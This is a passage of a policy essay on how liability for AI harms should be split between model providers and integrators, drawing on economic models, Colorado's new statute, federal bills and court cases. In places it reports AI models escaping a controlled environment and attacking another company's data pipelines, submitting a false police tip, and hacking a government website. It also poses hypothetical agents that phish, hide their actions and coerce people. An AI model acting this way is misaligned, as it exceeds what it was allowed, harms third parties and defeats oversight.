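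### Dividing AI liability by control

Recent proposals for AI still divide the loss, based on the decisions that led to it. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* separates five layers of human choice: the objective a developer sets, the system's training, its deployment, the user's instructions, and the duty to watch for harm afterwards. The developer is responsible for the model's abilities, tendencies and known failures. The deployer is responsible for the choice of application, its audience, its safeguards and its warnings. A court asks which decisions belong to each party and whether they caused foreseeable harm, then divides liability under ordinary comparative fault. If their contributions cannot be separated, the parties are jointly and severally liable.

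In one example, a chatbot fails to connect a user's prompt about a school shooting with later searches for a particular school's map and nearby gun shops. The article places more responsibility on the company that designed the chat interface and less on the developer of the underlying model, because the interface company cut the system's memory between turns and deployed it without safeguards. Likewise, an integrator that removes a model's safety features bears more of the liability, and the provider bears less.

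Layers help a court identify the companies that could have acted, but not what percentage of the liability each should bear. The article would give a company a larger share the more specific its intention and the more foreseeable the harm, but neither factor measures how much more effort a larger share would produce. Because each company's contribution is hard to prove, the article suggests borrowing from American law on the clean-up of polluted sites, where each contributor is liable for its share unless it proves otherwise. This would put the burden of proof on the companies, which know more about their own work than the victim does.

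Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, apply similar reasoning to who should decide whether an AI agent may operate a person's account on a digital platform. In their model, the user, the agent's provider and the platform each make investments that a contract cannot specify. User control works better when the user's and the provider's investments create most of the value, while platform control works better when protecting the platform's infrastructure, people's identities and third parties matters more.

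Their result concerns the right to refuse access, which a company can hold without paying for accidents. It still gives the pivotal-party view some support from outside auction theory, because the best arrangement again depends on whose investment matters most. It also shows that control alone is not enough, because when users control access, the agent's provider gets only part of the benefit of making the agent safer and so invests too little.

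### Colorado's rule on relative fault

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) comes close to turning this view into law. The governor signed it on 14 May 2026, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. It covers automated systems that materially influence decisions about people in education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. If such a decision breaks the state's anti-discrimination laws, a court must divide fault between developers and deployers according to "their relative fault for the violation".

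A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way that the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. Suppose a software company sells a program for summarising job applications, and an employer uses it to rank applicants by a score it was never meant to produce. If the ranking discriminates against older applicants, the employer may be liable but the software company is not. Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, calls such use "off-label". The statute also voids contract terms that would shift liability for a company's own discrimination onto the other company.

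Relative fault, however, is different from relative importance. A company that is indispensable to safety has zero fault if it has done everything a court could ask. The statute gives no formula for measuring fault, so a court could consider which company's work was pivotal, but does not have to.

The rule on off-label use is also more absolute than the model supports. Releasing the developer makes sense if it could not have prevented the misuse. If it could have blocked the ranking function at little cost, releasing it makes the employer bear the loss alone, which is the 0.50θ² outcome when the employer is pivotal. The rule also gives developers a reason to describe their intended uses narrowly. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) advises them that this documentation will be critical to avoiding liability. But a developer can still be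 liable for any use it advertises, even if its documentation excludes that use.

Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* summarises the new law as replacing joint and several liability with comparative fault, but the law's text does not go that far. It creates no new joint and several liability, leaves in place whatever existing law permits, and does not reduce a company's separate liability under other state laws. A victim may therefore still be able to collect the whole loss from one company where Colorado law already allows that.

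The statute's categories do not exactly match providers and integrators either. In a typical hiring product, one company trains the general model, another builds the screening tool, and an employer uses it. Under the statute, the company that builds the tool is a developer and the employer is the deployer, so the law mainly divides fault between those two. The model's provider counts as a developer only if it designed, marketed or otherwise intended its model to be a component of such a system. It does not count as one if someone built the model into such a system without the provider's actual knowledge.

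The law excludes many chatbots. A system that answers customers' questions is exempt if nobody intends or markets it for decisions in the seven areas and a usage policy forbids using its output for such decisions. Even without this exemption, the law would not cover the travel agency's refund chatbot, since holiday refunds are not in any of the seven areas. It also would not cover an accident in which the pharmacy's chatbot failed to warn a customer about a recalled medicine, because the claim would not be for discrimination.

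The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Zweifel-Keegan (2026) still gave that date in *A view from DC* on 20 November. The attorney general's office held a hearing on draft rules in October. Crenshaw (2026) wrote *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* for that hearing on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, and asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the start of companies' obligations under them. Arnold & Porter report that in July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which its governing statute may override Colorado's law. They also report that the commission pointed to the liability provisions as pressure on developers to alter what their models produce.

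## The view that the model provider should be liable

When a provider makes its model safer, every product built on it improves. If the travel agency's provider trains its model to indicate when it lacks information about a refund policy, every airline and hotel using the model benefits, while the agency's corrections help only the agency. People who favour provider liability add that the provider knows most about how its model fails and usually has the most money to compensate victims.

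The argument has become more prominent with AI agents, which act on their own, for instance by sending emails or making purchases. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, published by the website Just Security in December, argues that liability law for such systems has essential gaps, especially for model developers. In July, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published two model bills for legislators to adopt. In its summary of the first, *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), the Institute argues that only the developers of the most powerful models control those models' design, training data and testing. It adds that these developers use contracts to push liability onto deployers who can do little to test or fix the model. This is largely true of the model itself, but an integrator still decides what the finished product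 may read and do.

The first bill would treat these models as products and the developer as their manufacturer, unless someone else altered the model substantially and unforeseeably. Deployers could still share the liability. The second bill, which the institute summarises in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), would exempt integrators and make developers strictly liable for catastrophes. These include at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, from one event or over twelve months. Contracts that force others to cover a developer's liability would be void.

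### When the integrator cannot pay

Liability deters a company only up to the amount it can lose. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. That person treats the possible $100,000 liability exactly as if it were $30,000. Lawyers call such a party *judgment-proof*.

Suppose an integrator is worth €1 million, has no insurance, and sells a product with a 1% chance of causing €10 million of harm. The expected harm is €100,000, but under strict liability the integrator expects to pay only €10,000, because it cannot lose more than it has. A precaution that costs €8,000 and halves the chance of an accident would reduce expected harm by €50,000 but save the integrator only €5,000, so the integrator would skip it.

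A negligence rule reduces the problem. An integrator that takes a precaution the court requires escapes liability altogether and saves the full €10,000, so the €8,000 is worth spending. If the precaution cost €20,000, the integrator would skip it under either rule, even though it would still be well worth taking for society. Shavell proves more generally that, under negligence, a company starts to take proper care at a level of assets below the harm it could cause. This again depends on the court being able to tell whether the company took the precaution.

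A judgment-proof company also has too much reason to enter a risky business and too little reason to insure. In the example, nine-tenths of the premium for full cover would pay for losses the integrator could otherwise leave to its victims. A law could make insurance compulsory, but Shavell shows that this can reduce care if insurers cannot observe how careful their customers are. A law could instead require a minimum level of assets, but Shavell (2005) points out in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that this may shut out some companies that ought to be in the business.

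Another of Shavell's remedies is to extend liability to a party connected with the one that caused the harm, as the law does when it holds employers liable for their employees. This reduces risk to the extent that the connected party has assets at stake and can control the one that caused the harm. A large provider has the assets, but its control is weaker. It can refuse to supply an integrator or forbid certain uses, but it cannot make the integrator's staff read the transcripts.

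### Making the provider pay the remainder

Hay and Spier (2005), in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, ask who should pay when someone using a product, such as a gun or a lawnmower, injures a third person. In their model, both the manufacturer and the user can reduce the risk. If users can pay for all the harm they cause, they alone should be liable, because they will take proper care, pay extra for safety features that are worth the money, and buy the product only if it is worth its full cost, including injuries.

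If users cannot pay in full, the best strict liability rule in the basic model is to make the user pay what they can and the manufacturer pay the rest. Hay and Spier call this *residual-manufacturer liability*. In the €10 million accident, the integrator would pay €1 million and the provider €9 million. The provider would then have a reason to make the AI model safer, and the AI model's price would reflect the harm that integrators cannot pay for.

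This supports making the richer company pay even when the poorer one is pivotal. If the pharmacy whose list of recalled medicines is indispensable (θ = 0.7) can pay only a tenth of the loss and nobody pays the rest, the accident model gives a 4.9% chance of avoiding the accident. If the provider pays the other nine-tenths, the chance rises to 5.9%, the net benefit rises by about 16%, and the victim is compensated for the whole loss instead of a tenth of it.

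But the gain in safety is small. With the best split of liability, two solvent companies would avoid the accident 54% of the time. Spending by the provider cannot replace the pharmacy's work on the list. Provider liability prevents far more accidents where the provider can make up for a careless integrator, for example by blocking a dangerous action in the model itself.

Hay and Spier assume that buyers can see how safe a product is, so in their model, holding solvent users liable is enough to make manufacturers invest in safety. But an integrator cannot see most of a provider's testing, so it has little reason to pay extra for it. Providers may therefore need to be liable themselves, even when their integrators are rich.

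Their other results are less favourable. Suppose a product costs $10 to make. Of every 100 buyers, 99 are harmless and value it at $12.99, while one values it at $310.01 and will cause $300 of harm that he cannot pay for. If the manufacturer is liable and cannot tell the buyers apart, it has to charge $13 to cover production and the average harm. The harmless buyers leave, the price rises to $310, and only the harmful buyer remains. A provider that charged recipe apps and automated trading systems the same price could lose its safest customers this way. Providers can partly avoid this because they have some information about how integrators use their models and could charge more for risky uses.

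When manufacturers cannot tell which buyers are solvent, the residual rule leads solvent buyers to choose excessively safe products. Hay and Spier conclude that the rule is better than liability for users alone only if enough users are insolvent. Nobody has estimated that proportion for AI integrators.

### Accidents without a separate integrator

In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had attacked the data pipelines of another AI company, Hugging Face, during internal testing, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). No integrator had built anything on the models. The Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* reported that they broke out of a controlled environment and acted without human direction.

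In October, Anthropic described similar but smaller incidents in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Fortune reported that one model had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

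A rule that made only integrators liable would leave victims to bear the losses from such harms. However, the incidents are not evidence of how to divide a loss when an integrator is involved. Both companies disclosed what their models had done, but under provider liability, a company that expects to pay for what it finds may look less hard or report less. A duty to report incidents would reduce that risk, though it could not make a company look for problems.

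Sometimes the provider and the integrator are the same firm. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for the AI summaries that appear with its search results. Schneier (2026) reports in *AI and Liability* that the court rejected the arguments that users can check the answers themselves and know not to trust AI blindly. The court treated the summaries as "above all an expression of Google's business activities".

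Google both trains the model and runs the search page, so the court did not have to choose between the two roles. Its reasoning about business activities would apply at least as well to an integrator that publishes another company's output. Schneier himself argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. The ruling is weaker evidence for provider liability than for the principle that companies cannot escape liability by blaming the AI. The Future of Life Institute's bills would write that principle into law.

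### Weil's proposal for strict liability

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, has made the most detailed case for holding developers strictly liable. In *The case for AI liability* (2025), he argues that courts consider too narrow a question under negligence law. After a road accident, a court asks whether the driver was drunk or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have been safer. Weil expects courts to ask whether an AI company used established safety techniques, but not whether it should have built that kind of system at all. Strict liability would give the company a reason to consider both, and to look for precautions that no court yet knows about.

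Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, around a case in which no one seems to be at fault. A user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent sends phishing emails, steals people's identities and hides what it has done. To hold the developer liable under current law, the victims would have to identify a specific precaution that it failed to take. The bill would instead require them to show that the conduct would be a tort if a human had done it, and that neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended it or could reasonably have foreseen it. Weil argues that the model developer should be liable in that situation.

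Even the largest provider could not pay the damages from a big enough disaster. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. He therefore proposes making companies pay earlier, through punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse.

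In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) gives the example of an AI system that runs a drug trial and deceives and coerces people into taking part. One hundred people each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion. It awards each participant another $20 million so that the company also pays for that risk.

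The award depends heavily on the 0.2% estimate. If the true figure were 0.02%, the right amount would be $200 million. Weil replies that any policy on AI risk needs such an estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury can make a better one because it has seen how the system failed. American courts also usually require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, so judges or legislators would have to change that rule.

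The scheme also needs warning accidents, as Weil acknowledges. If a system this dangerous produced one only a tenth of the time, its developer would expect to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk, unless the court multiplied the award by ten. Weil also proposes compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, so that a more cautious insurer could hold back developers who underestimate the risk and would go ahead despite the threat of liability. Insurance would not make up for missing warning accidents, because insurers who expected none would also expect no punitive damages. Weil still found existing law inadequate in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (October 2026).

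### Congress and the White House

The main federal bill on AI product liability is the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced on 29 September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and let people sue in federal court when one causes harm, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*. The National Law Review reports that victims could sue a developer for designing a system badly, failing to warn of its dangers or breaking an explicit promise about it, and could also bring strict liability claims.

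Deployers could be liable for misuse or unauthorised modifications, but the National Law Review notes that they could seek dismissal if the developer is available and solvent. Under Hay and Spier's rule, by contrast, the user pays first and the manufacturer covers the shortfall. The bill would also apply to harm that occurred before its enactment, which may help victims but cannot change how careful companies were at the time.

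The bill has gained cosponsors but has not become law. PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation, lists Senators Peter Welch and Angus King as cosponsors since March 2026. Longterm Wiki's *S.2937* records that the bill was referred to the Judiciary Committee and lists its status as proposed. On 3 August, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which covers selected bills, listed only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

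The White House prefers lawsuits to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed when "creators are liable for what they build and generate". Stanciuc (2026), summarising a Bloomberg report in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, writes that the main US hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own. It is also unclear whether the company that built the model or the business that used it would be to blame. Bessent's "creators" could mean either, since an integrator creates the finished product.

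Two newer proposals would make developers liable. One, from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, would apply if developers failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities, which resembles a negligence rule. The other, a draft by Representative Lori Trahan, would hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care.

### Objections to provider liability

A provider cannot see or control every use of its model. The travel agency's provider did not know the refund terms, and making it pay for the agency's omission would do little to get those terms into the chatbot's instructions. The Future of Life Institute's exception for altered models would not help the provider, because the agency never altered the model. SB 358 handles the case better, because the agency could have foreseen the false promise, so the bill's special rule would not apply to the provider.

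SB 358 closes the gap in liability left when the integrator is innocent. But if a careless integrator goes bankrupt, the bill gives its victims no new claim against the provider, because the integrator could have foreseen the harm. Residual liability would give those victims a claim, but it would also make providers pay for carelessness they could not see.

Critics also worry that integrators will take less care if someone else pays, a concern similar to the "free pass" that Laufer and colleagues warned of. Hay and Spier's rule mostly avoids this problem for poor integrators, because they would still lose everything they had before the provider paid anything. The problem remains for solvent integrators, because every euro of liability that moves to the provider reduces the integrator's reason to take care. The Future of Life Institute's catastrophe bill would exempt integrators from its strict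 liability but leave existing negligence claims in place, so a careless integrator could presumably still be sued for negligence.

Others fear that liability would harm innovation. *How Should AI Liability Work?* warns that tort liability could bring the dynamism of the American software industry "to a dramatic halt". Weil answers that strict liability, properly applied, discourages only projects whose risks exceed their expected benefits, and that governments should subsidise wider benefits directly instead of letting companies impose their risks on others. Weil's argument assumes that courts get damages about right and that suppliers facing liability do not withdraw from the market. Ramakrishnan, writing in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, defends negligence, with qualifications, as the rule for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other AI systems are built.

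The objection is hardest to answer for *open-weight* models, whose developers publish the numbers that make up the model so that anyone can download, run and modify it. The developer cannot repair copies that others already hold, so the argument that one repair reaches every product fails. It also often earns nothing from the people who use those copies, so it cannot cover its expected liability by charging them more. The Future of Life Institute would still hold the developer strictly liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes, including those involving modified versions. Under such a rule, some developers would probably stop publishing their models.

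A defender can reply that publication is the developer's last chance to prevent such harm, which is a reason to make it consider the harm then. Weil thinks a developer could plausibly be liable if terrorists used a modified version of its open model to build a bioweapon. He sees no prospect of liability if the release only helped competitors catch up and a rival, under pressure, then released something dangerous. He suggests open models may need direct regulation.

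The forum post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* proposes instead to hold whoever runs an open model responsible for what it does. This would leave developers free to publish, and it works if the operator is a company like Google. But if the operator is an individual with few assets, the victim of a large accident would again recover only a small part of the loss.

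## The view that the integrator should be liable

A general-purpose model does nothing in a pharmacy or a travel agency until an integrator deploys it there. The integrator chooses the task, decides what the model may read and do, knows the customers and earns money from the product. It also acts last, so it can test the finished product and decide not to launch it.

These decisions matter most when the product is an agent. Hennis (2026), in *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction*, gives the example of a sales team that lets an agent edit its customer database and asks it to merge duplicate entries. The agent wrongly merges two separate entries and erases one customer's history. Hennis, who writes for a training company, holds the developer responsible for any fault in the merging logic, and the sales team responsible for giving the agent access without a review step and for using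 an untested instruction. A developer with thousands of customers could not have known that this team reviewed nothing.

On this reasoning, the integrator should bear some of the loss, possibly much of it, but not necessarily all. The best support for the stronger claim, that the provider should normally owe nothing, comes from American product law.

### The component-parts doctrine

Under the *component-parts doctrine* in American law, the maker of a sound part is not liable for harm from a dangerous product that someone else designed around it. The standard statement of the rule is section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1997), a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and scholars. California has the same rule, according to Justia's *CACI No. 1208. Component Parts Rule*, which reproduces the state's standard jury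 instruction.

A court first asks whether the part was defective in itself. If it was, and the defect caused the harm, the supplier is liable. If the part was sound, the supplier is liable only if it participated substantially in integrating the part into the product's design, the integration made the finished product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

The Tennessee Supreme Court adopted section 5 in *McArthur Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (2001). Komatsu had supplied presses for a factory that made microwave ovens. Each press had a light curtain, an infrared beam that stopped the line when interrupted. The factory's layout placed a robot inside the area protected by one beam, so the line could run only with that beam switched off. Davis, a worker, reached in to remove a piece of scrap metal, a colleague restarted the line, and the press crushed his hand. Davis's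 own expert witness said his criticism was of the line, not of the press as a separate machine. A federal trial court had ruled for Komatsu, and the appeals court asked the Tennessee court whether the doctrine was part of state law.

The answer depends heavily on what counts as substantial participation. A supplier participates substantially if it designs a part specifically for the finished product, helps to change the product so that the part will fit, or plays a large role in deciding which part the product needs. Following the buyer's specifications or giving technical advice about the part is not enough.

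Suppose a customer of the pharmacy falls ill after taking a recalled medicine. If the pharmacy left the recall off its list, the doctrine would place liability on the pharmacy alone. If the list was complete and the model misread it, the model may have been defective. If the provider's engineers helped design how the chatbot consults the list, the provider may be liable even if the model was not defective.

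The doctrine rests mainly on the difficulty of getting information. The Tennessee court explained that without the doctrine, a supplier would need enough expertise to check the decisions of every company that used its parts. This argument fits a press maker better than many AI providers. A provider that runs its model on its own servers receives every request and can refuse some of them, so it can easily learn about certain dangers, though it still doesn't know which recalls are missing from the pharmacy's list.

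Releasing the provider from all liability also has a drawback. In the accident model, a pivotal pharmacy prevents fewer accidents when it bears the whole loss than when its provider bears about a third of it. Under the doctrine, liability gives a provider no further reason to improve a model that is already good enough not to count as defective.

### When a general-purpose model is defective

Unlike a press, a language model has no single intended use against which to judge it. Its ability to invent plausible detail is useful to a novelist, but it misled the travel agency's customer.

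The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, has accepted a version of this argument. In 2024 it penalised Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews, and in December 2025 it set the order aside. According to Holland & Knight (2026), it did so because the original complaint had not alleged that Rytr wrote deceptive material itself, that the tool was inherently deceptive, or that Rytr had reason to know its users would break the law. In the new order, which Mondaq quotes, the agency also wrote that "almost all tools have both legal and illegal uses".

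The commission was applying a consumer-protection statute, not deciding who compensates accident victims. Its reasoning also concerns users who choose to deceive, whereas the pharmacy and the travel agency wanted correct answers. Nor does having many uses protect a part's supplier from liability. According to *The Buck Stops Here*, an article in the *Florida Bar Journal*, courts have traditionally held suppliers liable for a part with several uses if it is dangerous in most of them. A model that often failed to use the documents its integrator supplied would be unfit for answering questions about recipes, refunds or recalls, and a court could call it defective without identifying a single intended use.

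### Google as an alleged component maker

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the Character.AI companion chatbots, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She also sued Google, partly on the ground that it had made a component of the app. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida refused to dismiss that claim. The court had to assume Garcia's allegations were true at this stage, so it decided only that they would support a case against Google if proven.

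The founders of Character Technologies had developed language models at Google. The court held that Google would not be a component supplier merely because the app used technology similar to what Google had made public. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, and the court found that allegation sufficient. She alleged that the defect was the model's human-like manner, and that it led her son to read too much into the model's words.

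On substantial participation, the court relied on Garcia's allegation that without the processors Google provided through its cloud service, the app "wouldn't be a product". The court contrasted this with an earlier case in which the judge found no substantial participation by a company that had designed car seats together with the car maker Saturn.

The court counted the claim that Google's contribution was indispensable as evidence that Google took part in the integration. But that claim concerns whether Google was pivotal to the product's existence, not to its safety. A chatbot also needs electricity to exist, yet nobody would expect the power company to prevent bad advice.

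The ruling is also an uncertain guide for ordinary providers. Character Technologies had its own language model, so it was a provider as well as an integrator. When the court allowed a separate claim that Google had aided wrongdoing, it stressed that Google's services were available only to sophisticated customers and fitted Character Technologies' specific needs. A provider that sells the same access to everyone could argue that its case is different. That argument would be harder to make for a provider that sends engineers to build a customer's product.

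Google and Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle this lawsuit and several others. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported that the court had dismissed Garcia's case and given the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case. According to Fortune (2026), the companies did not disclose the terms, and the filings contained no admission of liability. Neither the order nor the settlement established that Google had supplied a defective component.

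### Companies that blame the software

In *Moffatt*, the case about the bereaved passenger, Air Canada argued in effect that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from an ordinary page or the chatbot. This early decision supports integrator liability towards the customer, who had dealt only with the airline. The tribunal did not decide how an airline and a model provider should divide the loss, because no provider took part in the case. As a small-claims decision, *Moffatt* also doesn't bind other courts.

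The chair of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, made a similar point about agents at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, when asked about an OpenAI agent that hacked an Australian government website. WCBM's *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (2026) quotes him objecting to the idea that agents have "wills and desires of their own". He said that in many cases where companies claimed an agent had broken loose, the audit trails showed that someone had instructed it. He concluded that "the man who wielded the hammer ought to suffer the consequences of his conduct".

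Which company counts as the one using the agent depends on the case. PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026) presented the remarks as a warning to businesses that use agents, while Hennis writes that Reuters took them to refer to the developers who instruct agents. Ferguson was answering a question about a developer's own agent. If the principle is that whoever instructs the agent is responsible, it covers OpenAI in that case and would usually cover the integrator in a finished product.

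The hammer is a poor comparison for some accidents, though. An agent in a finished product responds to the provider's training, the integrator's instructions and the customer's request. The travel agency's chatbot invented a refund policy that nobody had told it to offer. Liability in that case is unclear under a rule based on instructions, but not under one based on who could have supplied the missing terms.

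Ferguson's remarks also did not change the law, but Zweifel-Keegan thinks they will push companies to keep detailed logs of who authorised a task, what permissions the agent had and what limits applied. He also notes reports that the commission had opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. So the commission is still scrutinising providers, even though it set aside the Rytr order.

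### How much checking a deployer will pay for

A company that is liable for its chatbot may still expect to pay for only part of the harm, because some victims never sue and some harm spreads too widely to trace. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that this problem will grow. The cost of having an agent do a task is falling quickly, but the cost of having a person verify the result is not, because it depends on human time. People can judge a picture or a short piece of code in seconds, but an expert may need hours to review a long task. It then becomes rational for each firm to deploy agents without checking their work, because the firm keeps the gains while others share the risk.

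A deployer keeps adding checks until the cost of one more equals its share of the harm that check would prevent. If it expects to bear a fifth of the harm, it stops when another euro spent on checks would still prevent five euros of harm, whereas if it expects to bear all of it, it continues until another euro would prevent only one.

Catalini and colleagues call for liability rules that make firms bear the risk of rare but very large losses. Their theoretical argument applies to any company that deploys agents, including a provider that runs its own. Where checking is nearly impossible, making the integrator bear more of the loss would not lead to much more checking. The integrator would have to use fewer agents or give them less to do, which may be the right result for some tasks.

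They also warn against using one AI system to check another, because the two may miss the same errors. An integrator that cut its checking costs this way could wrongly believe it was being careful.

Xiao (2026), in *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation*, models a case in which checking is all or nothing. A physician on an online platform can confirm the AI's diagnosis in five minutes, with a 10% chance of error, or diagnose independently in ten minutes, with a 5% chance. With Xiao's illustrative figures, each error costs 2,000, so an independent diagnosis prevents an expected loss of 100 but costs the physician 60 in extra effort. The physician will therefore diagnose independently only if he bears more than 60% of the loss.

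The platform chooses a 40% share for physicians. Physicians below the threshold make the same number of errors whatever their share, so the platform's choice has no effect on safety. The platform only weighs the losses it can pass on against the legal and staffing trouble of doing so. Xiao finds that the gap between the platform's policy and the best one for society widens as errors become more costly.

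Xiao's parties are a platform and its physicians, but the threshold matters for providers and integrators too. In the auction and accident models, effort changes gradually with each party's share of liability. But if an integrator is choosing whether to have staff review the chatbot's answers, raising its share from 20% to 50% may have no effect. The threshold is lower when the harm is more serious. If an error cost 4,000 instead of 2,000, a share above 30% would be enough to make Xiao's physicians diagnose independently.

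### The RISE Act

The Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, which US Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would move liability towards professionals such as these physicians. It would give AI developers conditional immunity from civil lawsuits when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses their product to serve a client. To qualify, a developer would have to publish documents describing the model's design, abilities and limits. As of August 2026, Steptoe's tracker did not list the bill as enacted.

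In Xiao's model, errors halve when the physician's share of liability exceeds 60%, so a bigger share for the physician could be an improvement. But the model treats the AI's accuracy as fixed. A developer with immunity would have less reason to raise that accuracy, and the model cannot show whether this loss would outweigh the gain from more careful physicians. Publishing the AI's limits would help the physician decide when to rely on it, provided the developer knows those limits and describes them fully.

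### Objections to integrator liability

Many integrators are small, and some could not pay for a serious accident. *The Buck Stops Here* replies that victims face this risk in most product cases, and that a manufacturer's bankruptcy is no reason to pursue a parts supplier simply because it has money. That reply addresses fairness to the supplier but not deterrence. An integrator with little to lose has little reason to check its product, which is why Hay and Spier would make the manufacturer pay any damages left unpaid.

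Integrators also cannot retrain most models or inspect how they work. Defenders of integrator liability can answer that many useful precautions require neither. The sales team in Hennis's example needed only a review step, and the travel agency only had to supply its own refund terms. An integrator can also switch providers or decide not to launch. This answer is much weaker for faults that only retraining would fix, but stronger when the integrator has changed the model itself. Hennis points out that under the EU's product liability directive, a company that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, counts as its manufacturer.

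Integrators cannot detect some faults. Suppose the provider updates its model a week after the pharmacy tested its chatbot, and the new version occasionally skips the last item on a long list. The pharmacy could repeat its tests after every update, but it might still miss the fault, and a thousand other integrators would be doing the same search, which the provider could do once for all of them.

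The component-parts doctrine answers this objection in principle, because the supplier of a defective part remains liable. *The Buck Stops Here* adds that a supplier may also be liable for a sound part if it knows much more than the manufacturer about the danger of a particular use. This exception could matter a great deal for AI, since providers often know of weaknesses their customers have never seen. In practice, however, the pharmacy or the victim would have to prove the fault with evidence that the provider holds.

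If integrators had to pay without any such exception, the price of each product would reflect the harm it causes, even when nobody could have found the fault beforehand. Integrators would also have a reason to favour safer models, though they could act on it only if they could tell which models are safer. However, Laufer and colleagues find that a weak safety minimum that binds only integrators can leave the finished product less safe than no minimum at all.

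## The view that both should be exposed to the loss

Under a fourth view, each company should face the whole harm that its own carelessness would cause, whatever the other pays. Every rule discussed so far instead divides a single loss, so when one company pays less, the other company or the victim pays more. The argument for the fourth view starts from Holmström's 1982 theorem about teams.

### Why no division of the loss is enough

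The theorem applies when pay can depend on what a team produces but not on how hard each member works. In that case, no way of dividing the output leads every member to work as hard as would be best for the team.

Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, works through the proof, and the same reasoning applies to two companies that share a loss. Let B be the expected harm that one more unit of the provider's care would prevent, and C the cost of that unit. More care is worthwhile until B falls to C. But a provider that pays a share σ of the loss saves only σB, so it stops adding care sooner. Let B′ and C′ be the same quantities for the integrator.

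| | Provider stops when | Integrator stops when |
|---|---|---|
| Best for everyone | B = C | B′ = C′ |
| The two divide the loss | σB = C | (1 − σ)B′ = C′ |
| Each faces the whole loss | B = C | B′ = C′ |

Dividing the loss would give the best result only if each party bore all of it, with σ and 1 − σ both equal to 1, which is impossible. If the provider bears 40% of the loss and the integrator 60%, the provider stops testing when another euro would still prevent €2.50 of harm, and the integrator stops when another euro would still prevent about €1.67.

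A more complicated formula for dividing the loss does not help. Suppose the harm is €1,000 greater than it should be, and nobody can tell which company was careless. To deter both, the rule must charge each about €1,000 more, but there is only €1,000 of extra harm to divide. Border's proof uses this argument because the argument also covers rules under which a company's payment jumps at some threshold.

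### Charging each company the whole loss

The theorem assumes that the two companies together pay exactly what the victim lost. A law could instead charge each company the whole loss and give one payment to the victim and the other to the state. Jacob and Lovat (2016), in *Economic Analysis of Liability Apportionment Among Multiple Tortfeasors*, trace the underlying idea to the economist Arthur Pigou, who argued that people control a nuisance properly only if they have to take all of it into account.

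In the earlier example, where each precaution cost €60,000 and prevented €100,000 of harm, both companies would now take their precautions. In the pharmacy example, both would keep improving their work as long as another improvement prevented more harm than it cost. Each company's bill would include the whole expected loss, so any precaution that lowered its bill would also lower the total cost to society.

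Exposing both companies to the loss works less well when they can do the same job. Suppose that either could install a filter for €60,000, that one filter would prevent €100,000 of harm, and that a second would add nothing. Ideally, exactly one company installs it. If they have not agreed which one will, and neither can see what the other has done, one stable outcome is for each to install the filter with a probability of 40%. There is then a 36% chance that neither does and a 16% chance that both do.

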